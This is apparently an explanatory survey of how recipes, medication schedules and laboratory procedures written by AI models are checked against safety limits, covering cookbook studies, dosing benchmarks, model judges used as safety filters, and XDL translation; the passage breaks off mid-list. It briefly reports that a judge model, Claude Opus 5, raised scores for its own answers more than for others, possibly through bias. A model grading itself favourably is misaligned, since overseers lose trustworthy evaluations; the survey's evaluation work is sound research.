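A threshold check needs a number to compare with the limit, and most cookbook recipes don't provide one. *Evaluating food safety risk messages in popular cookbooks* (Levine, Chaifetz and Chapman, 2017) examined 29 popular cookbooks and found 1,497 recipes with raw animal ingredients that a cook could test with a digital thermometer. Only 123 of these recipes (8.2%) gave a final temperature, and only 89 (6% of the total) gave a correct one. The other 34 temperatures weren't safe, according to North Carolina State University's *Cookbooks Give Readers (Mostly) Bad Advice On Food Safety*. Nearly all the recipes offered less reliable signs, such as cooking time or the colour of the meat.

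Poultry recipes do somewhat better. Chambers, Godwin and Terry (2018), in *Recipes for Determining Doneness in Poultry Do Not Provide Appropriate Information*, found that about a third of 474 recipes gave a temperature, and roughly three quarters of those met the USDA minimum. But only 49 recipes explained where to put the thermometer, and about half of those explanations were at least partly wrong. So a recipe can give a safe temperature and still produce undercooked chicken because the thermometer was in the wrong place.

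These figures are a useful baseline for models. A chatbot that left the temperature out of nine recipes in ten would do about as well as the cookbooks. That rate would be unsurprising, since models learn from recipes that people have written.

#### When the omission is harmless

Godwin, Maughan and Chambers (2016), in *Food Safety*, tested whether recipes without temperatures produce unsafe food. Of the 226 egg recipes they collected, only two gave a final temperature, and 92% gave a cooking time. They then cooked a lemon pie, a quiche and a breakfast casserole three times each, with a thermometer in the centre.

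| Dish | Temperature at the recipe's stated time | Time taken to reach 71°C |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon pie (50 minutes) | 89–98°C | 24–36 minutes |
| Quiche (40–50 minutes) | 78–79°C after 40 minutes | 33–35 minutes |
| Casserole (45 minutes) | 61–66°C | 54–61 minutes |

The pies and quiches were still liquid at 71°C, so a cook who waited for them to set would heat them well past the safe temperature without knowing what it was. Omitting the temperature did no harm because the cook could see when the dish was done. That is harder to see with chicken. Chambers and colleagues cite a study in which almost 30% of cooks who didn't use a thermometer undercooked chicken breasts or turkey patties. A cook can't tell by looking whether canned beans are safe.

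All three casseroles were below 71°C at the stated time. They also looked runny, and Godwin and colleagues expect that most experienced cooks would have left them in the oven. The undercooking may be partly due to another missing parameter, the size of the "buttered baking dish." The researchers used one 8 inches square. In a wider dish, the mixture would have been shallower and cooked faster.

Even at 61°C, the casserole may not have been dangerous, because bacteria also die below the 71°C limit if the food stays hot for long enough. Holding whole egg at 60°C kills 90% of its *Salmonella* in about 0.17 minutes. Seven such reductions leave one bacterium in 10 million and take about 1.2 minutes (7 × 0.17). The 71°C limit is easier to use because the cook doesn't have to time anything, but a checker that treated every lower temperature as unsafe would raise some false alarms.

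The experiment covered only three recipes and didn't measure bacteria, but it gives a good reason not to count every missing temperature as a harmful error. It's better to check whether the cook has another sign that appears only once the food is safe.

### What models write about food

Nobody appears to have published an audit that gives current models several hundred ordinary requests for recipes and canning instructions, then compares every temperature, time and acid quantity with the official limits. The cookbook study's method could be used with few changes. Well-known incidents, such as the one with a supermarket's recipe bot, show that models can write unsafe recipes, but without such an audit there is no good estimate of how often today's models do so.

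An estimate would be useful because people now come across these recipes without asking for them. The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025) reports that Google increasingly shows cooks AI-generated summaries instead of sending them to food bloggers' tested recipes. In Oklahoma State University Extension's *Trust the Science and Preserve Food with Confidence* (2026), the food safety specialist Christi Evans warns that AI-generated canning advice can look reliable without being safe. Evans doesn't say how much of it is unsafe.

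The University of Idaho's *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?* (Verburg-Hamlett, 2024) is the closest thing to an audit of written procedures, though it covers documents for food businesses, not recipes. Verburg-Hamlett asked ChatGPT for a hazard analysis of raw milk, a policy on good manufacturing practices and a procedure for cleaning a commercial mixer. Some of the results were promising, while others "fell significantly short".

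The follow-up, Verburg-Hamlett's *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?* (2026), used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write three more documents. Each section earned 1 point if correct, 0.5 if potentially misleading and 0 if incorrect, though Verburg-Hamlett also gave some scores of 0.75.

| Document | Score | A fault that Verburg-Hamlett found |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire for suppliers | 82.1% | Doesn't ask which allergens the product contains |
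| Pest management programme | 86.1% | Puts bait stations indoors |
| Internal audit policy | 97.7% | Suggests that only key areas need a yearly audit |

The pest programme shows how a good average can hide a serious fault. Verburg-Hamlett calls the monitoring advice critically inaccurate, because bait stations belong outside and indoor monitoring must rely on live traps. The section with this mistake scored 0.5, the same as the section that put the pest-control company's contact details in the policy, where someone would have to update them after every change of provider. Each fault lowered the programme's total by half a point out of nine, although only the first could contaminate food.

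The programme was too lax about bait, but it also banned pesticide use during production, which Verburg-Hamlett considers too strict for plants that run around the clock and often need sprays on doorways and walls.

The study used only one expert, one model and one answer to each request, and Verburg-Hamlett notes that another session might produce different answers. The study shows what kinds of mistakes an expert should look for, but its percentages aren't error rates for chatbots in general. None of the three documents includes a cooking temperature or a canning time, so the results provide little evidence about the limits home cooks depend on.

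A less formal trial also found omitted hazards. Proulx, a professor of food technology, described in a 2024 column for *Food in Canada* asking three chatbots about safety testing for apple juice that keeps at room temperature. Two of them left out an important hazard, patulin, which is a toxin from mould on apples. The chatbots did suggest testing for *Listeria* and other microbes that Proulx considered largely irrelevant to pasteurised juice.

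Ferguson reports in *Insights on Artificial Intelligence Use in Food Safety* (2026) that food company employees quietly use AI to write HACCP plans, even at companies that insist they don't use AI. The FSA Science Council, which advises the UK's Food Standards Agency, accepts AI as an aid but says it must not replace human judgement at HACCP decision points.

#### Allergens and substitutions

For someone with a food allergy, the simplest safe limit for the allergen is zero, so one wrong ingredient can make a recipe unsafe. *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, a 2025 review, describes a 2023 test in which Niszczota and Rybicka had ChatGPT write diets for people with various food allergies. ChatGPT usually left out the allergens, but it put almond milk in a nut-free diet and made mistakes with portions and calories. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the study is mainly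 of historical interest, but the almond milk error still shows why checking for allergens takes more than a search for the word "nut".

Replacing an allergen can also spoil the dish. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (2025) tested small models trained on recipes. Two of them showed promising allergen safety when making substitutions, but their recipes became less coherent. An egg-free cake, for example, may fall apart if nothing else binds it.

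*Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (2026) examines whether the plans provide enough nutrients, and *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026) covers questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. Neither compares cooking instructions with temperature limits. The Utah State researchers did study recipes, but they asked people how appealing and practical the recipes seemed. AI-written recipes scored about the same as students' recipes for ease and preparation time, but those ratings are little evidence of whether chicken cooked as instructed would reach 74°C.

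### Scores for quantities, times and temperatures

Some researchers have developed scores that give more weight to numbers than BLEU or BERTScore do. *Losses that Cook* (Ottoborgo, Rege Cambrin and Garza, 2026) uses a program to extract the ingredients, quantities, actions, times and temperatures from a generated recipe and compares them with those in a reference recipe. Ingredient recall is the share of the reference's ingredients that the model included. Quantity precision is the share of those ingredients that have the right amount. Time and temperature precision measure how accurate the stated times and temperatures are. Step distance counts the changes needed to turn the generated steps into the reference steps.

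The researchers used the scores to test a new way of training small models to write pasta, rice and sandwich recipes. Ordinary training uses cross-entropy, which treats an error in "and" much like an error in "eggs". The new method gives cross-entropy a weight of 0.6 and adds two terms weighted 0.2 each. The first, Dice loss, rewards overlap between the predicted and correct words. The second represents each word in an ingredient list as a point, with related words close together, and measures how far the predicted points would have to move to match the correct ones.

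| Score (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, no recipe training | Qwen3 4B, ordinary recipe training | Qwen3 4B, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 88.5 | 88.8 | 91.0 |
| Ingredient recall | 37.5 | 36.0 | 47.1 |
| Quantity precision | 44.5 | 50.9 | 65.1 |
| Time precision | 36.9 | 52.1 | 62.0 |
| Temperature precision | 76.9 | 61.9 | 67.9 |

The three models have nearly the same BERTScore, but their quantity precision differs by up to 21 points. The separate scores for quantities, times and temperatures are more informative, and they show that Gemini did better on temperatures but worse on quantities and times. However, low scores don't mean that most of the recipes would fail. A model can lose points for using a different sauce from the reference recipe, and the two Qwen models had an advantage because they had trained on recipes from the same collection as the references.

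Three people with cooking experience compared the two Qwen models' recipes for 64 dishes. They noted 46 errors with ordinary training and 15 with the new method, so the improvement seems real. But time-related errors rose from three to seven, even though time precision had improved by 10 points. The counts are too small to prove that times got worse. They do suggest that a model can match the reference's times more often without making fewer timing mistakes that a cook would notice.

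Like any plain comparison with a reference, these scores are a weak measure of safety because they don't reflect which side of a limit an error falls on. The precision scores are also a poor guide to omissions, because a missing temperature isn't counted as wrong and an ingredient the model leaves out doesn't count towards quantity precision.

Similarity in meaning doesn't show whether a substitution is safe either. A score based on related words could treat replacing cow's milk with almond milk as a small error, because both are kinds of milk with similar uses, but for someone with a nut allergy it could be the worst error in the recipe.

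Reference data can also be wrong, so a model could learn it perfectly and still be bad at scaling recipes. Ottoborgo and colleagues added 235 cooking questions to their training data, including one about scaling a carbonara recipe from two servings to four. The supplied answer doubles the pasta to 400 g but leaves the cheese, egg yolks and cured pork unchanged. Another answer gives 400 g of spaghetti for two people, twice the amount in the original two-serving recipe.

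Before comparing numbers, a program also has to work out which ingredients and steps correspond. In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (Kvapil and Fajčík, 2025), people compared 20 model-written recipes with recipes online. Pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on ingredients but only 74% of the time on the actions in the steps. The best automatic system reached 78% on ingredients. Matching is difficult partly because a single step in one recipe may correspond to three in another.

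Ottoborgo and colleagues suggest checking that the times and temperatures in generated recipes fall within set ranges before anyone uses them. This would bring the scores closer to the published safety limits if the ranges account for the conditions. For the green beans, a program would need to extract the time, jar size, altitude, pressure and type of gauge, and ask for any that were missing. A simpler check that accepted anything from 20 to 25 minutes would still pass the quart jars at 20 minutes.

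## Medication instructions rated by clinicians

Medicines come with published limits, but the right dose also depends on the patient's weight, kidney function, allergies and other drugs. Researchers therefore usually ask doctors, nurses or pharmacists to judge the instructions a model writes.

A medication schedule gives the drug, the dose and its unit, how often to take it, how to time it around food and other drugs, and when to stop. An error in any of these can be dangerous. A misplaced decimal point changes the dose tenfold, and writing milligrams instead of micrograms changes it a thousandfold. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them even though the drug, dose and unit are correct.

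### A tenfold error in one dose

Children's doses are especially prone to error because someone has to calculate them. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical example. A child weighing 10 kg needs 10 mg of the painkiller dipyrone per kilogram. The 50 ml bottle contains 1.25 g in every 5 ml. How many millilitres should the child get?

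1. The dose is 10 kg × 10 mg/kg = 100 mg.
2. The strength is 1,250 mg ÷ 5 ml = 250 mg/ml.
3. The volume is 100 mg ÷ 250 mg/ml = 0.4 ml.

Suppose the person or model doing the calculation wrongly converts 1.25 g to 125 mg. They then get a strength of 25 mg/ml and a volume of 4 ml, so the child receives 1,000 mg. A volume of 4 ml doesn't look odd, and a parent could easily measure it with an oral syringe.

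Hospital staff make the same mistake. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* analysed 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit. Eleven gave enough detail to identify the mechanism, and six of those were decimal errors. Five of the six resulted in ten times the intended rate, for example when someone set a pump to 0.3 ml of norepinephrine an hour instead of 0.03.

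Confusing two strengths of a drug can have the same effect. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* gives two correct doses of adrenaline: 0.01 ml/kg of a 1:1,000 solution into a muscle, or 0.1 ml/kg of a 1:10,000 solution into a vein. Both contain the same amount of the drug. Someone who gives the larger volume of the stronger solution gives ten times the correct dose.

### Questions about colonoscopy preparation

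Before a colonoscopy, patients have to empty their bowels by following a written schedule. At Ohio State University's medical centre, they change their diet five days ahead, drink half of a laxative solution at 6 pm the day before and the rest six hours before the procedure. About 20% of these procedures are postponed because patients haven't read, understood or followed the instructions.

*Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer patients' questions. Each model had the full instructions in its prompt and played both the patient and the coach in 250 dialogues of three to seven questions. A physician, a medical resident and a medical student rated 50 dialogues from each of four models. They called an error harmful if following the advice could plausibly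 leave the bowel poorly prepared, break a medication or fasting rule, or cause a cancellation.

| | Mistral Large | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated | 251 | 237 | 250 | 231 |
| Answers with no error | 68.1% | 78.1% | 90.8% | 93.5% |
| Dialogues with no error | 18% | 38% | 62% | 76% |
| Errors | 114 | 58 | 28 | 17 |
| Harmful errors | 37 | 30 | 11 | 11 |
| Harmful share of errors | 32% | 52% | 39% | 65% |
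| Answers with a harmful error | 13.1% | 12.7% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

Omissions were the most common error overall, affecting 29 of Mistral Large's answers and four of o3's. Timing errors fell from 26 answers with Mistral Large to one with o3, and reasoning errors, such as allowing a restricted food, fell from 27 to four. Many of the harmful errors were also omissions, such as failing to mention that the patient needs a driver, that liquids are off limits for the last two hours, or that special rules apply to diabetes tablets.

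#### Fewer harmful errors but a larger share

o3 made fewer harmful errors than Mistral Large, but they were a larger share of its total because harmless errors fell even faster. Harmless errors dropped from 77 to 6, or by 92%, and harmful ones from 37 to 11, or by 70%. One likely reason is that Mistral Large often gave extremely brief answers and confused the roles of patient and provider more than the other models did. A missing warning is harder to eliminate, because the model has to think of something the patient didn't ask about.

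o3's 65% is based on only 17 errors, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The share also doesn't rise steadily with accuracy, since GPT-4.1 is more accurate than Llama but has a lower share.

Accuracy alone would exaggerate the gain in safety. o3's share of wrong answers was about a fifth of Mistral Large's, but its share of harmful answers was a third of Mistral Large's. o3 was also more accurate than GPT-4.1, but it gave ten harmful answers and GPT-4.1 gave nine, a difference too small to rank them by safety. The percentage of errors that are harmful would be a poor substitute for accuracy, because a model whose only error in a thousand answers was harmful would score 100%. The number of harmful answers per hundred is more useful to a patient.

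#### A model judge as a safety filter

Kaumenova and colleagues also tried using another model, DeepSeek-R1, to catch the errors. Its ratings matched the experts' on 86% of 252 answers. Its precision of 56% and recall of 58% imply that about 40 of the answers were wrong, so a program that approved every answer would have scored 84%. The answers from GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, were rated only by DeepSeek-R1, which marked 93.1% of them correct.

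The researchers then replaced every answer the judge rejected with advice to contact the healthcare provider. This removed 22 of Mistral Large's 33 harmful answers, but only one of GPT-4.1's nine and one of o3's ten. The filter helped least with the models a hospital would be most likely to use. It also sent some patients to their provider unnecessarily, which the error rates don't reflect.

The patients were simulated, and real patients may ask vaguer or more complicated questions. The models were also given the correct instructions, so the study measures how well they apply a schedule and provides little evidence of how well they would write one from memory.

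### Medication advice for people with HIV

For *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 55 real questions about HIV drugs from a Beijing hospital. In March 2026 they asked the free versions of five chatbots each question once, in Chinese. Two pharmacists scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reliability, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

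One question concerned rilpivirine, an HIV drug that the body absorbs poorly if the patient takes an antacid too close in time to it. The reference answer is a gap of 4 hours, but ChatGPT-5.2 recommended 2. A patient could take the right dose every day and still absorb too little of the drug, which can allow the virus to become resistant.

The order of the two medicines also matters. The US prescribing information for rilpivirine allows an antacid at least 2 hours before the drug or at least 4 hours after it, so ChatGPT's advice is safe in one order but not the other. The reference answer leaves out this distinction. Huang and colleagues called ChatGPT's answer a partial error, but they didn't call another chatbot, Doubao, wrong for recommending "more than 2 h", which would allow a gap of 3 hours.

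ChatGPT also wrote that patients could take ainuovirine with or without food, although they must take it on an empty stomach. Its answer about a missed dose of Biktarvy was to take the pill as soon as possible, but left out the 18-hour limit, after which the patient should skip the missed dose.

ChatGPT averaged 2.78 for accuracy, and the others between 3.93 and 4.44. The language, the Chinese guidelines and the use of free versions may all have put ChatGPT at a disadvantage, so the ranking might not hold in other settings. Doubao scored 4.87 for clarity but only 3.93 for accuracy, another sign that clear answers can be wrong. The pharmacists didn't rate harm, so it's unclear from the averages how many answers could have hurt someone.

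### From dose arithmetic to dosing decisions

Earlier models did badly on complicated cases. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in the autumn of 2023 by having them write drug regimens for seven fictional intensive-care patients. Seven pharmacists reviewed every regimen and saw a life-threatening recommendation in 16% of reviews for GPT-4 and 57% for Claude 2. One model recommended 250 ml of a very concentrated salt solution for a patient with raised pressure in the skull, when the usual amount is 30 ml.

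By mid-2024, the best models had little trouble with simple calculations. Levin and colleagues gave nine dose calculations like the dipyrone example to three models and 101 nurses who worked with children. The nurses averaged 93%. GPT-4o and a Claude model got all nine right, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B got six. But unlike many real questions, each one supplied the numbers and made clear what to calculate.

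*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder task with 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from the discussion site Reddit. The correct answer to each is yes, no, or not enough information. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. It had checked the daily maximum of 4,000 mg but not the limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose.

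The table shows results for three of the eight models. A false approval is a case in which the model approved a dose that the rules prohibit.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54.3% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| False approvals | 48.2% | 22.8% | 14.9% |
| Missing information recognised | 9.5% | 69.0% | 78.6% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra were almost equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. Many of GPT-5.6-terra's errors were answers that it didn't have enough information, which is a mistake when the rules clearly prohibit the dose but is unlikely to hurt anyone.

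Kousar and colleagues then gave the models a checklist that included earlier doses and the time since the last one. False approvals fell for all eight models. GPT-5.4-mini's fell to zero, but its accuracy fell to 31%, slightly lower than if it had always answered yes. Giving the models the dosing facts instead of the checklist raised accuracy for all eight but made six of them worse at noticing missing information, possibly because models that are given the rules apply them too readily.

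Asking the same question again catches only some errors. *User Beware*, a series of cases about patients with kidney impairment, warns that identical prompts can produce different doses, and a reader who sees two different doses knows to check. But a model can also repeat a wrong answer. In Kousar and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer 94% of the time, and that answer was right only 55% of the time.

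A tapering schedule, which lowers the dose in stages until the patient stops taking the drug, would be a harder test because each stage depends on the previous one. None of these studies tested a current model on writing one.

### Errors planted in clinical text

Medical researchers also test models by planting errors. MEDEC, one of the tests in the collection *Medmarks* (2026), has 3,848 clinical texts. The model has to decide whether a text contains an error and, if so, find the sentence and correct it. Only about 15–20% of the errors concern treatments or drugs, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), so a model could score well overall and still do poorly on doses.

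Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar test, *MedErrBench*, in English, Chinese and Arabic. On the English texts, GPT-4o correctly classified whether there was an error 60% of the time (chance is 50%) and located the error only 35% of the time. The best model, Doubao-1.5, scored 78% on detecting errors and 77% on locating them. Most of the models are now old, and the errors have no severity labels.

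Other studies test the methods for scoring medical answers. HealthBench, for example, has a rubric for each question, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of many model-written answers and scored the original and altered versions with the same rubric. Most often, the two versions got the same score. In one example, multiplying a dose by a hundred did not change the score.

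Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original beat the altered version, counting a tie as half a win. HealthBench scored 0.60, and its professional version scored about 0.5, no better than chance. Errors in doses and thresholds were among the hardest to detect, because a rubric can expose a wrong dose only if its writer included the right one.

Looking up each claim online worked better. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, it caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

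In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 faults in actions that AI agents took using patient records, such as ordering potassium or recording vital signs. Six open models judged the runs. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't distinguish them from the faulty ones. They did far better when they saw every action and the data from the patient's record.

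Even then, the judges missed about half of the cases in which an agent reported a value that contradicted the record. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, the judge noted the contradiction in the explanation but didn't treat it as a reason to object.

### What counts as harm, and who agrees

Ghafouri assigned harm levels by rule, without clinician review. A dose ten times too high always gets the highest level, and one ten times too low gets the next. Chase and colleagues instead let each pharmacist decide what counted as "life-threatening". For each of GPT-3.5's seven regimens, at least one pharmacist reported a life-threatening recommendation, but only 19 of the 49 reviews reported one. The danger rate is therefore 100% if one pharmacist's report is enough to count a regimen as dangerous, and 39% if every review counts equally.

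In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as starting a particular antibiotic, for 100 real cases in which one doctor asked another for advice. Their scale combines how appropriate an action is with how much harm would follow from taking it wrongly or leaving it out. Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

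More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so raters who look only for wrong advice would miss most of them. *IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from wrong advice in all six models it tested. Claude Opus, one of the six, assigned the harm scores.

Raters agree most when they only have to compare an answer with a written rule.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
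|---|---|---|
| Kousar and colleagues | Whether the rules allow a dose | 96.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Scores from 1 to 5 | 86.6% |
| Kaumenova and colleagues | Whether an answer follows the instructions | 82% |
| Farrow and colleagues | Whether an error would change diagnosis or treatment | 69.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | How appropriate or harmful an action is | 95.5% within two points |

Farrow and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the errors, which is barely more than chance. They answered yes about 80% of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree on 68%. Most of the disagreement concerned problems such as overconfidence and invented evidence, and agreement rises to 84% when four such categories are excluded. The reviewers strongly agreed that dose errors matter.

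Model judges may not provide a more consistent standard. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which Nasser compared the scores different model judges gave and found that their agreement was hardly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04).

### What dose limits catch and miss

Hospitals already use software that checks a dose against a minimum and a maximum, which are much like the critical limits in food safety. For example, a checker might accept 5 to 20 mg of dipyrone per kilogram of body weight. These limits are invented for illustration.

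| Fault in the schedule for the 10 kg child | Dose the checker sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ml instead of 0.4 ml | 100 mg/kg | Caught |
| 0.6 ml instead of 0.4 ml | 15 mg/kg | Missed |
| Weight of 22 pounds entered as 22 kg | 10 mg/kg (really 22) | Missed |
| A dose every 2 hours instead of every 6 | 10 mg/kg | Missed without a daily limit |
| The child is allergic to dipyrone | 10 mg/kg | Missed |

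Narrower limits would catch the 0.6 ml dose but also reject some doses that doctors intended. For drugs such as norepinephrine, which staff adjust according to the patient's blood pressure, the normal range is wide, and even a large error may fall inside it.

Ghafouri's experiment shows how a rule-based checker and model judges can complement each other. The checker applied rules about doses, agreement with the patient's record and required blood tests. The last column gives the share of faults that a majority of the six judges flagged.

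| Planted fault | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Right number with the wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Required blood test skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |

The checker probably missed most of the unit errors because the number hadn't changed. Such an error can greatly change the dose. One milliequivalent of potassium weighs about 39 mg, so a patient who gets 40 mg instead of 40 milliequivalents receives about a fortieth of the dose. Together, the checker and the judges caught 97% of the planted faults. False alarms would still be a problem in ordinary use, because if 1% of an agent's runs were faulty, three quarters of the best judge's warnings would be wrong.

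A rule checker also needs the dose in a form it can read. Kousar and colleagues built a simple one for their paracetamol and ibuprofen questions, but it could process only 38 of the 230 and got 13 of those right. A schedule with separate fields for drug, dose, unit and interval would be much easier to check than a question typed into a chatbot.

A checker needs the patient's record to catch some errors. *RxEval* (2026), a test of prescribing, describes cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed facts stated in the record, such as an allergy, or failed to infer from blood tests that a patient's kidneys were impaired and adjust the prescription. A dose within the standard limits can be too high for a patient with impaired kidneys, and a checker with only those limits would approve it.

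## Laboratory procedures: expert review, formal translation and bench tests

Routine laboratory procedures are easier to try out than medication schedules, which nobody would test on a patient. But a trial takes time and materials, so it makes sense to start with checks that use less of both. An expert can read the procedure, and a program can check a version of it written in a formal language, before a person or a robot carries it out.

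### Adapting a published protocol

Biologists often adapt a published protocol to a new experiment, and changing one step may require changing a later one. Suppose a student dissolves a sample in twice the usual volume of buffer, a solution that keeps the acidity steady. The sample is then half as concentrated, so 1 ml taken in a later step contains half as much material.

Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, tested whether models can work out such consequences. They compared published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments on Benchling, a platform for laboratory work. The differences gave them 149 questions about 96 protocols. Each question has a rubric, and at least two scientists with doctorates and three years' experience reviewed both. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave each point in the rubric a grade g of 0, 1 or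 2. If w is the weight of a point, the score is:

score = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (2w₁ + 2w₂ + … + 2wₙ)

Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%, although all of them could search the web. Keeping the best of ten answers to each question would raise Claude Opus 5's score to 75.3%, but a scientist would have to identify the best one.

An answer loses points for omissions as well as errors, and perhaps for solving the problem differently from the scientist whose change the rubric describes, so a score of 59.2% doesn't mean that 41% of the advice was wrong. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult questions and didn't have human experts answer them, so nobody knows how a working biologist would score. The models did fairly well at drawing conclusions from results but worse at judging which cause was most likely or which approach an expert would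 prefer.

The scores also depend on the judge. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the questions, it gave the same grade 81.2% of the time and raised the average score by 5.7 points. It raised the score for its own answers by 10.6 points, more than for any other model, which could be bias. The top five models stayed in the same order.

Experts can also review a procedure detail by detail. In *LeMat-Synth* (2025), eleven experts did this for 80 synthesis procedures that models had extracted from 36 scientific papers. They scored the materials, equipment and conditions separately, and noted anything missing, wrong or invented. They could check every detail against the original paper, which isn't possible when the procedure is new.

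### Recognising hazards

An expert who checks whether a procedure will work may still overlook a danger. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on laboratory hazards, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 scenarios. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only questions, at 86.6%. In the scenarios, the models had to list the hazards themselves, and none scored above 70%.

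| What the model had to list | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most common hazards | 70.3% |
| Harm to the laboratory environment | 63.8% |
| Most likely accidents | 56.4% |
| Improper operation | 52.9% |

The last row is the closest to single-step errors because it covers mistakes people make, which a HAZOP team would look for with its guide words. In one scenario, students heat flammable solvents in open containers on hot plates. GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but omitted burns from hot containers and the danger of breathing the vapour.

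The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored highest for listing hazards, at 67.9%, partly because it wrote longer lists with more chances of a match. Very long lists aren't much use to a student, though, and GPT-4o did better when every model had to list the same number of hazards.

Giving the models safety documents often lowered their scores, including those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues suspect that general safety advice distracted the models from the details of the scenario. The information a checker consults should therefore be about the step being checked.

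These models are now old, and current ones probably recognise more hazards. The gap between choosing an answer and listing hazards unprompted may take longer to close, since newer models also did much better on multiple-choice questions about protocols than at diagnosing planted errors. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 10% already regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% had moderate to high trust in the suggestions.

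### Translating a procedure into a formal language

In a formal language, each step must use an operation from a fixed list, and each operation has set fields for the material, vessel and amount. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes XDL, a prominent formal language for chemistry. An XDL procedure declares its reagents and vessels, then applies operations such as Add, Stir and Filter. A compiler combines the procedure with a map of the available equipment and translates it into commands for those machines.

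Take a teaching-laboratory task, making 500 ml of 0.1 M hydrochloric acid from a bottle of 1 M acid. (M means moles per litre, a unit of concentration.) The written instruction is "Put 450 ml of water in a 1-litre beaker, add 50 ml of the acid and stir for a minute." The translation goes as follows:

1. List the materials, which are water and 1 M hydrochloric acid.
2. List the vessels, here one beaker that holds 1 litre.
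3. Split the sentence into single actions and match each one to an operation.
4. Fill in the vessel, material and amount, with units.
5. Check the result and compile it into commands.

After step 4, the procedure looks like this.

| Operation | Vessel | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Beaker | Water | 450 ml |
| Add | Beaker | Hydrochloric acid, 1 M | 50 ml |
| Stir | Beaker | None | 1 minute |

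In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one short instruction to wash a plate of samples four times became 34 robot commands. The researchers use a language model only to turn the text into structured steps and to separate the work of people from that of the robot. Fixed rules then produce the commands, and a second model compares them with the original text. LabCompiler, by Li and colleagues, also has an intermediate stage, which represents the experiment as a graph that doesn't depend on any particular device.

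#### What a compiler can reject

How many errors a compiler catches depends on what its authors told it about the equipment and the units.

| Fault in the translated procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| The acid isn't in the list of materials | Rejected |
| The Stir operation has no vessel | Rejected |
| 450 litres of water instead of 450 ml | Rejected if the compiler knows the beaker's capacity |
| "50" of acid, with no unit | Rejected if the compiler requires units |
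| 5 ml of acid instead of 50 ml | Accepted |
| Drying a product at 150°C instead of 50°C | Accepted if the oven can reach 150°C |

A program could catch the 5 ml error if the procedure also stated the target concentration. The correct version gives 1 M × 50 ml / 500 ml = 0.1 M, while 5 ml of acid in 450 ml of water gives only about 0.011 M. A concentration calculation would not catch the drying temperature error. For that, the program would need the highest temperature the product can withstand, a critical limit like those in food safety.

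### Errors that a valid program can contain

*Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023) describes CLAIRify, an early system in which a GPT-3 model wrote XDL. A rule-based verifier returned a list of errors, and the model tried again, up to ten times. The system produced valid programs for 105 of 108 organic chemistry procedures, compared with 92 for an older rule-based translator.

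The verifier found 642 errors across those procedures. Nearly half (306) were required properties that the model had left out, and only 15 were undeclared materials or equipment. In a trial on ten procedures, the model produced no valid programs when told only that its program was wrong, but ten when given the faulty program and the list of errors.

Chemists then compared the finished programs with the written procedures. They preferred CLAIRify's version for 75 of the procedures and the older translator's for 13, but still found several kinds of error:

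- The program gave "boiling point" as a temperature or "until it becomes white" as a time.
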